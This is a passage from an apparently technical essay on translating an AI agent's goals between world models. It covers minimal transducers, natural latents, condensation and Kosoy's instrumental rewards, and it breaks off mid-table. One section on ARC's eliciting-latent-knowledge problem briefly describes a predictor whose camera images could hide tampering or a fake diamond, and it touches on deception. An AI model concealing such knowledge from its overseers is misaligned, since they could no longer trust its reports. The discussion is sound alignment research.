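The canonical dimension detects this. For any sequence of actions and outputs, each state of a transducer has a probability of producing those outputs from those actions when the transducer starts in that state. For a transducer with n states, these probabilities form a vector with n entries. The canonical dimension d is the dimension of the space that all such vectors span, and sequences of up to n steps are enough to find it. In the three-state model, with the states in the order red, black and unknown, seeing red gives the vector (1, 0, ½) and seeing black gives (0, 1, ½). The last entry is the average of the other two for sequences of any length, so d is 2 although the model has three states. Bisimulation merges states only when their entries always agree, so it does not remove a state whose entries are a mixture of the others.

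Rosas and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that if d equals n, no transducer with fewer states can generate the same behaviour. The two-state model meets this condition, since its vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) span two dimensions. But some behaviours have no transducer that meets it, and where one exists, Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm for constructing it. Relaxing the test for merging does not help, because merging states that are only roughly alike changes the behaviour.

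For a deck of thirteen cards, they compare the 13! possible orders with a predictive model of roughly 13² states, which records how many cards of each colour the robot has seen since the last shuffle. These two counts are enough to forecast the next card on the first pass through the deck. On a second pass the order of the colours also matters, so the true minimal predictive model is larger. With six red cards and seven black, it has 3,431 states, while a model that tracks only the actual pattern of colours has 1,716.

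Even a model that passes the test of Theorem 1 need not be the only one of its size. Consider a process that emits a 0 or a 1 at each step and takes no actions. The flipping-bit model explains it by a hidden bit that starts at random. The output equals the bit with probability 3/4, and then the bit flips with probability 1/4. The sticky model also has a hidden bit that starts at random, but here the output equals the bit with probability only 5/8. If the output matched the bit, the bit keeps its value with probability 9/10, and if it did not match, a fair coin sets the next bit. Bayes' rule gives the following beliefs and forecasts:

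| Outputs so far | Probability that the bit is 1 (flipping-bit) | Probability that the bit is 1 (sticky) | Probability that the next output is 1 (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.750 | 0.563 |
| 1, 1 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.583 |
| 1, 0 | 0.429 | 0.357 | 0.464 |

The two models make the same forecasts after every sequence. Whenever one model's belief is ½ + x, the other's is ½ + 2x, and this remains true after every update. Both have two states and canonical dimension 2, so no smaller model exists, but they are not relabellings of each other. The rule "use the model with the fewest states" therefore doesn't determine which one to use.

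Suppose an agent uses the sticky model and wants its bit to be 1, so it assigns utility 1 to that state and 0 to the other. To give every situation the same expected utility in the flipping-bit model, we would have to assign 1.5 to the state where the bit is 1 and −0.5 to the other. The arithmetic is consistent, but the result is odd. The original goal was to be in a particular state, but the translated utilities both fall outside the original range, and no state in the flipping-bit model corresponds to success.

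### Negative probabilities and quantum memory

The minimal model is unique again if the numbers inside a model need not be probabilities. Rosas and colleagues define a generalised transducer, in which the entries of the state vector must add up to 1 but may be negative, and likewise for the transition matrices. Only the final predictions must be genuine probabilities. They prove (Theorem 2) that a linear transformation can always reduce a generalised transducer to one with fewer states and the same behaviour if its canonical dimension is below its number of states. In practice, one puts the vectors that define the canonical dimension into a matrix, applies a singular value decomposition (which finds the independent directions in the matrix), and discards the directions that contribute nothing.

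The resulting minimum is unique only up to a change of basis. The flipping-bit and sticky models are the same generalised transducer in two coordinate systems, and infinitely many others would work equally well. Suppose we choose coordinates in which a belief of ½ + x in the flipping-bit model becomes ½ + x/2. All the forecasts stay correct, but moving from the second state to the first and emitting a 1 now has probability −3/32, which cancels the +3/32 probability of staying in the second state and emitting a 1. Nobody can simulate such a model by drawing its next state at random, and it is hard to say what its states would represent.

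Rosas and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability. Generalised transducers need the least memory, but their states are opaque. Ordinary transducers have states we can sample and perhaps name, but they may be larger, and bisimulation may not find the smallest one. This makes translating values awkward, because the class with the most reliable minimum is also the one whose individual states mean the least. A utility function can still be a linear function on the whole space, but it cannot depend on which axis we call state 1.

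The dependence on class is stronger when quantum models are allowed. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) describes three classes of random process without actions. The classical class contains every process that a finite-state hidden Markov model (a transducer without inputs) can generate. The quantum class contains those that a finite-dimensional quantum system can generate under repeated measurement. The post-quantum class allows any finite-dimensional generalised probabilistic theory, a framework that includes classical and quantum theory as special cases and also permits other kinds of state. Each class strictly contains the one before. Riechers and colleagues credit the last step, that some post-quantum processes have no finite quantum model, to recent work by Fanizza and colleagues.

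The reason is geometric. If a classical memory has n states, the possible beliefs about it form a simplex, which is a triangle for three states and a tetrahedron for four. Its n corners are the states of certainty. The states of a qubit, the simplest quantum memory, form a ball. Every point on the surface is a state of certainty, and the interior points are mixtures. Some processes move beliefs around this ball in ways that no shape with finitely many corners can reproduce. Riechers and colleagues give an example called the Bloch Walk, in which the beliefs lie in a flat slice through the ball. One qubit can generate it, but a hidden Markov model would need infinitely many states. No finite-dimensional quantum system can generate another of their examples, the Moon process.

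A linear model can also describe the Bloch Walk using at most four real dimensions, because a quantum memory of dimension d needs at most d² and a qubit has d = 2. The same predictions therefore require infinitely many states in a classical model but only one qubit in a quantum model. Every process has a classical model if infinitely many states are allowed, so this hierarchy concerns size and does not show that quantum processes contain anything that classical models must leave out. But anyone who defines the canonical model as the smallest one must first specify which kind of memory counts. Ordinary hardware does not settle that choice, since neural networks trained on such processes appear to use the compact versions.

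### Other ways to be minimal

A model's size can also be measured by its entropy, the average amount of information needed to record which state it is in. A model that divides its time equally between two states has an entropy of 1 bit, while a model that spends 98% of its time in one state and 1% in each of two others has more states but an entropy of about 0.16 bits. Rosas and colleagues, citing Loomis and Crutchfield, note that the model with the least entropy may not be the one with the fewest states for the same behaviour.

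The purpose of the model matters too. An investigator who wants to know how an AI agent brought about a bad outcome needs to reason from later events to earlier ones. Some transducers can run backwards and still generate the same behaviour. Rosas and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when the next state and the current action give as much information about the current state as the next state and the complete list of actions. The deck of cards with shuffling fails this condition. If, instead of shuffling, the robot could move the bottom card to the top, the condition would hold because every action could be undone.

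A channel that repeats the agent's last action cannot be reversed into a transducer, because the action would then determine an output that came before it, and a transducer's past outputs cannot depend on future actions. An investigator can still compute beliefs about the starting state from everything that happened later, but those beliefs may not form a model of the behaviour, whereas correctly updated beliefs about the present always do. Rosas and colleagues conclude that no single world model is best for every use, and they recommend different kinds for efficient simulation, for studying what an agent can learn, and for tracing causes.

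### Whether an agent's position settles the class

The natural reply is that an agent can't freely choose its class of models. Its state comes from its own history, so its model is predictive, and the minimal predictive model is unique. On this view, the end-marking automaton and the model that tracks the real order of a shuffled deck are irrelevant, because their states depend on things no agent could yet know.

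This answers much of the sceptic's case. Agents with the flipping-bit model and the sticky model hold different beliefs, but each row of the table above is a single state of the ε-transducer, and both agents' beliefs reduce to it. An agent that tracks the two-card deck must have a state for "unknown", whatever it thinks cards are made of. The measures of size no longer conflict either, because the predictive model with the fewest states also has the least entropy. The remaining question, a small one of convention, is whether the state should include the latest observation. Rosas and colleagues say that models which include it reduce to a time-shifted version of the ε-transducer, but they leave the details to a later publication.

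The reply also gives a reason, independent of taste, for the choice of class. Quine's linguist had only the speakers' behaviour to go on. Here the speaker is an agent, and we also know that its state is a product of its own past. That seems enough to determine what the agent has learned about its future observations.

It determines less about how the agent stores what it has learned. The ε-transducer may have infinitely many states, as it does in the hidden-bit environment, and Rosas and colleagues note that these can form fractal patterns in the space of beliefs. A finite machine cannot list them all, so it has to compute with coordinates, such as the probability that a hidden bit is 1, and those coordinates come from a hidden-state model or a choice of basis. The variables that an investigator would find inside the machine are therefore not unique, even though the reply removed that problem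 for the states. The linear redundancy also remains. In the two-card deck, "unknown" is an even mixture of the other two states, and removing it would leave a smaller model that is no longer predictive.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's state keeps everything relevant to prediction. An agent with limited memory may compute its state from its history and still forget something relevant. Its state then contains no information about the future beyond what is in the history, but it does not generate the full behaviour either, and it is not guaranteed to reduce to the ε-transducer.

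A harder problem is that the people whose goals are being translated rarely state them in terms of their own information. A programmer who asks for diamond is talking about carbon atoms, which belong to a hidden-state model of the world, and the reply excludes such models. One can replace the programmer's model with the beliefs it would produce, and the goal with its expected value under those beliefs. But then the difference between the flipping-bit and sticky models matters again. After an output of 1, one agent thinks its hidden bit is 1 with probability 0.625 and the other with probability 0.75. Both are in the same state of the ε-transducer, and no future observation will show whether either has described the hidden bit correctly.

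## A third view: translating single concepts with natural latents

A programmer who asks for diamond has one concept in mind, while the ε-transducer is a set of states for the whole world. Neither the case for a canonical model nor the case against it explains how to get from states to concepts. Suppose the four-location corridor also has a lamp that the agent can see and switch on and off. The minimal model now has eight states, which people would describe with two variables, location and lamp. Someone who wants the lamp on need not care about location.

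"The lamp is on" divides the eight states into two groups of four. There are 127 ways to divide eight states into two groups, and the uniqueness theorem treats them all alike. If two agents can match every state, any grouping one picks carries over to the other. But if their models match only in places, as with de Blanc's corridors, it would help to know which groupings are real parts of the world and likely to carry over.

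### Splitting a model into modules

In the corridor, moving never changes the lamp and switching never changes the location. Two small models running side by side would therefore make the same predictions as the eight-state model. In *From monoliths to modules*, Boyd, Nowak and colleagues work out when one can split a large transducer into smaller ones in this way.

Their main example is an imaginary Mars rover that runs on solar power. It sends commands to its motors and heater, and it records camera images, light, outside temperature, internal temperature and battery voltage. The hidden variables are its position, the weather, the battery's charge and the true internal temperature. A module consists of some outputs Y and hidden variables R, driven by the remaining observables X. It is a genuine transducer if its present hidden state, together with future inputs, makes the past irrelevant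 to its future. Boyd and colleagues measure the departure from this condition with a quantity they call Intransducibility:

Σₜ I(future R and Y ; past X, Y and R | present R, future X)

This is zero exactly when X can drive Y through R. The algorithm looks for the smallest group of observables and hidden variables that passes the test and whose removal leaves a working model of the rest. It removes that group as a module and repeats the search until it finds no more. On the rover, it first removes the camera and the position, because the images depend on the motor commands only through position. Battery and internal temperature each fail the test alone, because the battery's efficiency depends on temperature and the heater needs power, so the algorithm removes them together. The weather, which no command affects, forms another module.

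A second version of the algorithm doesn't need the hidden variables. It checks whether the supposed outputs carry information about future inputs that past inputs don't. If so, the supposed outputs cannot be outputs of those inputs. Each module found this way has its own behaviour and hence its own ε-transducer, so the parts are canonical once the division into modules is settled.

The division is not always unique, because several groups may tie for smallest and different choices can lead to different modules. Boyd and colleagues start from a list of named variables, such as image and voltage, and sort these into modules rather than splitting a single stream of observations into parts. The method needs probabilities over long histories, and it excludes feedback loops, although an agent's actions usually depend on what it has seen. Nobody has yet reported trying it on a trained world model,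 though there is some evidence that transformers represent different factors separately.

### Alice, Bob and two observables

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from Quine's problem in *Natural Latents* and ask when a single variable in one agent's model must reappear in another's, leaving the rest of the model alone. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have each learned a probabilistic model of the same two observables, X₁ and X₂, and their models assign the same probability to every pair of values. Each model also has a latent, a hidden variable that helps explain the observables, and the two latents may be quite different. Alice wants to know when her latent is certain to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

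Some restriction on Bob is necessary, because otherwise his latent could be an unrelated coin toss. Wentworth and Lorell require each agent's latent Λ to account for the whole connection between the observables. Once Λ is known, they must be independent:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ)

They call this mediation. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two photographs of one bicycle, which is equally likely to be red or blue. A separate coin toss decides whether each photograph shows the left or the right side. Alice's latent is the colour. It mediates because, once she knows the colour, she can learn nothing more about the second photograph from the first. Bob's latent is the colour together with the side shown in the first photograph. It also mediates, though it doesn't need to include the side. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, since dropping the side leaves the colour, but Bob's is not a function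 of hers.

Alice's latent has a property that Bob's lacks, called redundancy. A latent is redundant if it can be recovered from each observable alone, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Alice's latent is redundant because either photograph shows the colour. Bob's fails because the second photograph does not show which side appears in the first. In the approximate version, the entropy H(Λ | Xᵢ) must be at most some small ε for each observable. This entropy is the average number of bits still needed to determine Λ after seeing Xᵢ. A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

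### Why any mediator determines a redundant variable

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that if Λ mediates between the observables and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′. They explain that both observables contain the information in Λ′, and any information the two share must flow through Λ.

The exact case has a short proof. Given any value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Both equal Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself and must be constant. Each value of Λ therefore determines Λ′.

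With two observables and small errors, the theorem becomes

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where ε_med is the mutual information that remains between the observables given Λ, and ε_red is the redundancy error of Λ′.

Since a natural latent is redundant, every mediator determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator. It is also the largest redundant variable, because it mediates and so determines every other redundant variable. If two agents both have natural latents over the same observables, each latent determines the other, so the two are isomorphic. Like the minimal automaton, a natural latent is unique up to relabelling, but it is a single variable instead of a whole model.

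Their second theorem is that, under these assumptions, only a natural latent gives Alice her guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once X₁ is fixed it is independent of X₂, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, each observable must determine it, which is the redundancy condition. Her latent also mediates by assumption, so it must be natural.

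The argument proves slightly more than the theorem because it doesn't use mediation on Alice's side. Any variable she can recover from each observable is therefore a function of every mediator Bob could use. If she has a utility function U over the colour of the bicycle, and f maps Bob's latent to the colour, the translated utility is U∘f. This has the same form as de Blanc's U∘φ, and like φ, f maps from the other model to the one in which the goal was stated.

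The theorem guarantees only that the information about colour is somewhere in Bob's latent. He could, for example, use the first photograph, X₁, as his latent, since its pixels determine the colour. But he may have no separate variable for colour, and f could be hard to find.

### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the errors with a coin of unknown bias. Carol thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and records the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with a second batch of 1,000 flips, and the two batches are the observables.

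The bias mediates exactly (ε_med = 0) because the flips are independent once it is known. Carol's first median is the redundant variable. She can determine it with certainty from the first batch and can usually infer it from the second, but not if the coin is nearly fair. Wentworth and Lorell compute that the remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits. As a check, they note that 1,000 flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is substantially uncertain only when the bias is in a band about 0.06 wide around one half, where the uncertainty is at most one bit.

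The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median. They leave the proof that 0.058 is enough as an exercise. A direct calculation puts the actual uncertainty at about 0.04 bits, so the general bound is three times too high here but still useful.

However, the median is not a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one bit of that. Even after Carol learns that the first batch had more heads than tails, she can still learn a lot about the second batch from the exact number of heads in the first.

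The bias is a better candidate, and Wentworth and Lorell describe a die's bias as approximately natural in an informal example. But an exact bias has infinitely many digits, and 1,000 flips settle only the first one or two. If we round the coin's bias into ten equal bands, one batch leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the band, and the band leaves at least 0.8 bits of the information the batches share unexplained. Finer bands would explain more but be harder to recover. Even in a textbook case, it may be impossible to make both errors very small.

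How the data is divided into observables also matters, because the error bounds grow with the number of observables. Treating 1,000 rolls of a die as 1,000 observables gives a poor bound, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating them as two batches of 500.

### How the two guarantees compare

The canonical-model theorem matches all of two agents' states, but it requires them to agree on every prediction for every course of action. With natural latents, the agents need to agree only about two observables. Their models may also have hidden states that no agent could know, which the canonical-model theorem excludes. The error bound contains no unknown constant, unlike the one in Cifuentes's robustness result. But the guarantee covers only one variable at a time, and the basic theorem doesn't include actions.

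The difference helps explain the case of the flipping-bit and sticky models, which made identical forecasts but had hidden bits that did not correspond. Even after an endless run of 1s, an agent never assigns a probability above 0.69 to its bit being 1 in the flipping-bit model, or above 0.87 in the sticky one. Neither bit is redundant, so there was no reason to expect a goal about it to translate. A person can check a concept for redundancy in advance, without knowing the other agent's model.

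The two approaches can also be combined. Let X₁ be an agent's past experience and X₂ its future experience, for some fixed course of action. The state of the ε-transducer mediates between them, because someone who knows the state learns nothing more about the future from the past. By the first theorem, this state determines every variable that one could recover from the past alone and also from the future alone, so the canonical model keeps all such concepts.

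That does not yet pick out the lamp. In the corridor, the whole state can be worked out from the past, or from a suitable future, so all 127 groupings are redundant. Isolating the lamp would require narrower observables, such as the brightness of two patches of wall that have only the lamp in common.

This approach works well for De Blanc's first example, the agent with a goal about temperature. In a gas at equilibrium, any moderately large chunk gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature. Chunks far enough apart are also nearly independent once the temperature is known. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect temperature to be an approximate natural latent. If an agent replaces atoms with quantum fields in its model but still predicts the chunks correctly and explains why they are correlated, its new latents must approximately determine the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell suggest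 that a scientist could use the same reasoning to work out which concepts will survive the next theory.

Redundancy in the world helps because it leaves the other agent so little choice. If a fact shows up in only one place, an agent can predict everything else without it. A fact that shows up in many places creates correlations among them, and any model that explains those correlations has to contain the fact. (Redundancy inside a network, where one system stores the same thing several times, is a separate matter and tends to make concepts harder to read out.)

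### Condensation: many concepts at once

A single natural latent covers all its observables, whereas human concepts overlap and nest. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with whole systems of latents. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk. Visitors arrive with several questions at once, and a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text fetched. Anything two answers have in common should go into one notebook with both tags, since otherwise the clerk will sometimes fetch it twice.

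In the mathematical version, the questions are the given variables and the notebooks are latents, each labelled with the variables it contributes to. The latents that contribute to a variable must together be enough to recover it. The score for a set of variables is the total entropy of all latents that contribute to any of them, counting only the entropy each latent adds to the more widely shared latents above it. This score is always at least the joint entropy of the set, and a condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every set.

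The bicycle photographs show what this rules out. Each contains two bits, one for colour and one for side, and the pair contains three:

| How the information is organised | First photograph | Second photograph | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour shared, each side separate | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Colour and first side shared, second side separate (Bob) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing shared | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Least possible | 2 | 2 | 3 |

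Bob's way is as good as any for storing both photographs, which is all that ordinary compression optimises for. But to answer a question about the second photograph alone, he also has to fetch the side shown in the first, which he doesn't need. Only the organisation that treats colour as a separate shared item has the lowest score in every column.

Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same variables agree. According to *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026), this means that each latent in one, bundled with all the latents above it, is a function of the corresponding bundle in the other. If the scores are only close to perfect, information may end up in neighbouring concepts, but a more general theorem puts an upper limit on how much information can't be recovered from a slightly larger bundle.

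Their example has 36 points on a plane, in four clusters that form two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones scores badly on a late point because it brings in the whole sequence. A neural network that turns one vector of noise into all 36 points scores well only on the complete set. A model with variables for group centres, cluster centres and cluster shape comes close to the minimum on most sets. It is not perfect because a single point does not determine its cluster's exact centre.

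Gillen and Chiang also prove that an approximate natural latent always yields a condensation with at most double the error. Conversely, a condensation yields a weaker kind of natural latent for any set of observables, one that can still be recovered when any one of those observables is left out. Gillen and Chiang also prove that agreement between natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's agreement theorem. Condensation therefore extends the theory from one concept to a hierarchy, and it comes closer to describing how a model divides into concepts than either the ε-transducer or a single natural latent does.

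Perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, even approximately, and as Demski points out, the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed. Two people's concepts may also fail to match one to one. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) gives the example of a random walk, whose position goes up or down by one at each step. One can summarise the walk by its position at a few chosen times and fill in the rest by repeated subdivision, but two people may choose different times. Each variable in one summary then corresponds approximately to a small group of variables in the other. A similar problem may arise with a tree and its branches, if nobody can estimate the tree's overall shape without looking at the branches.

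### The dispute over natural abstractions

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is more controversial than the mathematics. The hypothesis is that the physical world contains many variables of this kind, that most everyday human concepts are among them, and that a wide range of minds will come to use them. If this is true, an advanced AI would probably have something close to our concept of a tree or a diamond, and ontology identification would be much easier.

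The first doubt is whether natural latents exist often enough. An exact one exists only if each observable alone determines some shared value, and the observables are independent given that value. Wentworth and Lorell accept that many distributions have none, and that the interesting cases are usually approximate. They suggest that agents who want to communicate should look for parts of the world that do have natural latents and use words for those. This seems right for communication, but a person with a goal cannot always swap it for one that translates better. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) takes another route, showing that a learner can identify hidden concepts from sufficiently diverse classes of data. It also gives partial guarantees where the conditions hold only for some concepts.

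Translation with natural latents also assumes that the agents agree about the observables, and an AI worth worrying about may predict much better than people do. Small disagreements are acceptable, because if Alice's probabilities satisfy an independence condition exactly and Bob's are close to hers, Bob's satisfy it approximately. This does not cover large disagreements. The agents must also agree on how to divide experience into X₁ and X₂, and Demski observes that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. The problem of parts has therefore moved from the states to the observables, where it is probably easier. Two agents can divide a gas into regions without sharing any theory of gases, and many different divisions give the same temperature.

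The things people value may not qualify as natural latents, even if their other concepts do. Someone might care whether a patient felt pain during an operation that she cannot remember and that no instrument recorded. Most things people care about leave more traces, but approximation is a risk for them too. If a disaster has a probability of one in a thousand, whether it happens has an entropy of only 0.011 bits. Entropy doesn't depend on how much an outcome matters, so Bob's latent could omit the disaster entirely and stay well within the 0.12-bit bound of the coin example, even if Alice wants to prevent it more than anything else.

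The last disagreement is about the evidence that minds converge on the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, that neural networks contain many features people can interpret, and that researchers can merge separately trained networks. But babies share a biology, and the networks learned mostly from photographs and text that people made. People chose what to photograph and write about, and they designed the cameras around human vision. Networks trained on such data could converge on human concepts even if the world favoured no particular set.

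A sceptic can object that, in the gas example, someone has to choose the size of the chunks, and that temperature has a different physical basis in a gas of molecules than in radiation. Someone does have to choose the chunk size, but a wide range of sizes gives the same answer. The theorem allows for different physical bases because it lets each observable reveal the latent through a different function. According to Demski, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's view too objective and prefers to think of concepts as something agents can share without there being one correct set. Demski adds that the mathematics of condensation does not reflect this preference, since it gives conditions under which one set is correct.

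Agreement from shared data might be good enough for translating values, as long as AI systems continue to learn mainly from people. It would be weaker support than agreement from the world, because a developer could remove it by changing the training data. Networks trained on data that people did little to select, such as simulations of quantum systems, would be a better test of which kind of agreement we have.

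## Whether the minimal model keeps what people value

A utility function can be carried over to a minimal model if and only if it gives the same value to any states that the reduction merges into one. Otherwise the merged state would need more than one value.

The modulo-4 counter displays only whether its count is even. A utility function over its states is a list of four numbers, and the minimal model keeps only lists of the form (x, y, x, y). A randomly chosen list would almost certainly not have this form, but people's goals aren't random, and many concern things that eventually make a visible difference. It therefore matters which goals are lost and whether anything can replace them.

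### Replacing a lost distinction with an average

Suppose the agent wants the count to be a multiple of 4, so its utility is 1 at count 0 and 0 elsewhere. The minimal model merges counts 0 and 2 into a single state, E, so they must share one value. If p is the probability that the count is 0 when the display is even, the value with the smallest expected squared error is p, which is 0.5 when the two counts are equally likely.

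The behaviour does not determine p. Suppose the counter starts at 0 with probability q and at 2 otherwise. Whatever q is, the display starts at even and switches with every 1. But two 1s exchange counts 0 and 2, so they change p from q to 1 − q while the minimal machine returns to E. A fixed value for E is therefore right only if q is 0.5. If q is 0.9, leaving the counter alone has an expected utility of 0.9 and entering two 1s has 0.1, yet the minimal model gives the agent no reason to prefer either. We could avoid probabilities by choosing the value for E with the smallest worst-case error, but that value is also 0.5, and the agent would still be indifferent.

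An agent that knows the counter started at 0 can work out the exact count by tallying its own inputs. The minimal model drops this tally because it makes no difference to any future display. People care about many facts of this kind, such as whether someone kept a promise that has left no trace. The model that stores the whole history preserves these facts, since they are functions of the history. That model is also unique for a given behaviour, so it too could serve as a canonical target, though a very large one. It would not help an agent that has already discarded the history. For example, an agent that has kept only the count modulo 6 cannot tell whether the count is a multiple of 4.

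### Differences that no observation reveals

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, illustrates a related problem with a diamond in a vault. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a machine-learning system is excellent at predicting what the vault's cameras will see over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will stay there, but the images could be the same if someone tampered with the cameras or left a fake in its place. According to ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the system may still contain the information that someone tampered with a camera. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the system to report such facts.

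Whether a minimal model keeps the difference between a real diamond and a fake depends on what the agent can do besides look at the images. If the agent can open the vault and scratch the stone, and only a real diamond passes this test, the hidden states "real" and "fake" are not equivalent. Before the test, the agent may have the same history in both cases, and so be in the same state of the ε-transducer. That state fixes the probability that the stone would pass. If the probability is 0.9, and a real diamond is worth 1 and a fake 0, the state is worth 0.9. This is also an average, but here the behaviour determines the odds, because they predict the result of a test the agent could carry out.

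Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, makes the same distinction. In her example of a goal that cannot be learned, two states have different rewards but no experiment can tell them apart. Two hypotheses about how actions lead to these states recommend different actions. The agent can average the reward over its prior beliefs and act on the result, but it will never find out which hypothesis is correct. Kosoy compares this to someone who cares about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence makes no difference to the world. A donor who helps prevent malaria in a distant country may never see the result either, but the people helped exist and others can check how they are.

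Kosoy therefore assigns rewards to "instrumental states", which are defined by the observable consequences of every course of action. Rosas and colleagues identify this construction with the one behind the ε-transducer. The reward must vary continuously, and if a state is indistinguishable from a lottery over two others, its reward must be the average of theirs, weighted by the lottery's probabilities. Kosoy proves that these reward functions are exactly the ones an agent can estimate by experiment. Each has an experiment that is certain to end eventually and whose average result equals the reward of the state in which it began. The experiment may destroy what it measures. In one of her examples, an agent shapes scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box, and opening the shutter to look at them ruins their shape.

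Kosoy's rule about mixtures requires more than giving merged states the same value. In the two-card deck, the state "unknown" is an even mixture of "red on top" and "black on top". Suppose an agent values both of these at 1 and "unknown" at 0. The reduction merges none of these states, so the value function survives, but it breaks the rule. The agent cares about knowing the order of the cards rather than about the cards themselves. That seems legitimate, so the rule is better understood as a test of whether a goal is about the environment.

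A more serious loss is that the minimal model can't distinguish outcomes that differ only after the agent stops observing anything. Kosoy imagines a bodyguard robot that can save its client only by blocking bullets with its own body. If the robot receives the same special observation forever after its destruction, all the futures in which it no longer exists are a single instrumental state. The robot must give that state the same reward whether or not the client survives, so the reduction removes its reason to sacrifice itself. People who make wills or buy life insurance also care about what happens after they are gone, and others can observe those outcomes.

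Kosoy considers letting the robot continue as a "ghost" that observes but cannot act, but finds this fragile. Another option is to allow rewards that depend on unobservable differences, but then there is no guarantee that the agent can learn what to do. She prefers to combine observable rewards during the agent's life with guidance from an external advisor about what happens afterwards, and leaves the mathematics for future work. All three options add something that the behaviour alone does not contain.

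Even a perfect method of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) would not recover a distinction that a system never represented. *Is ELK enough?* describes plausible cases in which a plan contains all the information needed to locate the diamond, yet some reasonable kinds of predictor would report that the diamond is in the vault regardless of where it is. One reply is that ELK aims only to extract what the system knows, and that a system cannot exploit a fact it lacks. This partly addresses the worry about deception but not the one about translation, because a system's ignorance can also cause a goal to fail.

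### Adding sensors, actions or rewards

If a difference matters but doesn't show up in any experiment, one natural fix is to add observations or actions until it does. As long as the old ones remain, this can only split classes of merged states, because any experiment that separated two states before still separates them. Suppose we add a light to the modulo-4 counter that comes on at multiples of 4. The light distinguishes count 0 from count 2. It also distinguishes 1 from 3, since one more 1 turns the light on only from 3. The minimal model now keeps all four states, so it can represent every utility function over them.

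But the modulo-6 counter doesn't include the light, so the two agents no longer have models of the same behaviour. If someone installs a real light, the second agent can watch it and learn to track the count modulo 4 as well. If the light exists only in the theory, somebody has to decide when it would come on in the second agent's model, which is the translation problem again. In the extreme case, we could make every state directly observable. No states would merge and no goal would be lost, but two models built differently would have nothing in common to translate through.

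Someone must therefore choose what to add, based on what matters to them. An insurer may care only whether a stone has the resale value of a diamond. A jeweller may want a test of its crystal structure. An heir may want the stone her grandmother wore, and a complete record of its movements would distinguish it from an atom-for-atom copy, but no test of the stone itself would. Each would specify a different interface and get a different minimal model. Automata theory can be used to find the right minimal model for each interface, but not to rank the interfaces.

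This objection is weaker than it looks when extra sensors are easy to add. A designer doesn't need to know exactly which distinctions matter, because extra observations never erase a distinction, although unnecessary ones use memory and make it harder for agents to agree. People can often list many tests that a real diamond should pass even if they can't define a diamond. Adding sensors doesn't help when a goal concerns something no sensor could detect, or when nobody has thought of the relevant test.

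Another way to protect a goal is to include reward in the outputs. Rosas and colleagues note in *AI in a vat* that an outcome may combine an observation with a reward signal. Bisimulation then separates any two states that lead to different rewards under some course of action. If the modulo-4 counter outputs its utility alongside the display, all four states remain distinct, as they do with the light.

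This works well for one agent that wants to compress its own model without damaging its goal, but it is circular for translation between agents. To minimise the second agent's model in the same way, we would have to attach a reward to each of its states, and those rewards are the translated utility function we are trying to find. The minimal model would also change with the goal, so it would no longer describe the world independently of what anyone wants.

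Including reward can still help someone check a proposed translation of the first agent's utility function. They can attach each agent's utility function to its model as an output, minimise both models and see whether the results are isomorphic. The translation into the modulo-6 counter passes this test when the goal is an even display. When the goal is a multiple of 4, every proposal fails, because no labelling of six states produces a reward at every fourth 1.

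The circularity also disappears if the reward is a real signal that both agents receive, such as a score from a person, since each agent can then learn to predict it. But that brings back the reward signal that de Blanc wanted to avoid.

### When the two models disagree

So far both agents have made the same predictions. The models of de Blanc's corridors, with four and five locations, make different ones.

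Both corridors are already minimal, because every pair of states in each has some experiment that separates it, which leaves no states to merge. In the four-location corridor, the agent's view distinguishes each end from everywhere else, and one move to the right takes the agent from location 2 to another interior location but from location 3 to the right end. In the five-location corridor, locations 2, 3 and 4 look the same. Of these, only location 4 is one move to the right from an end, and only location 2 is one move to the left from an end.

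The canonical models have four and five states, so they aren't isomorphic. No map from one to the other can preserve the outputs and transitions exactly either, because such a map would preserve behaviour, and three moves to the right from the left end reach the right end only in the old corridor. In fact, no state in one corridor is equivalent to any state in the other. If two were, moving both agents left until they reached the wall would lead to equivalent states, so the two left ends would be equivalent, but three moves to the right distinguish them. The canonical models are easy to compute, but they provide no translation.

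Kosoy's approach does provide one here, because an experiment that the agent can perform in one corridor also has a meaning in the other. "Look, and score 1 if this is the right end" picks out location 4 in the old corridor and location 5 in the new one. An interior goal is more difficult. Suppose the goal was to stand in old location 3. Two experiments could define it:

| Experiment | Old corridor | New corridor |
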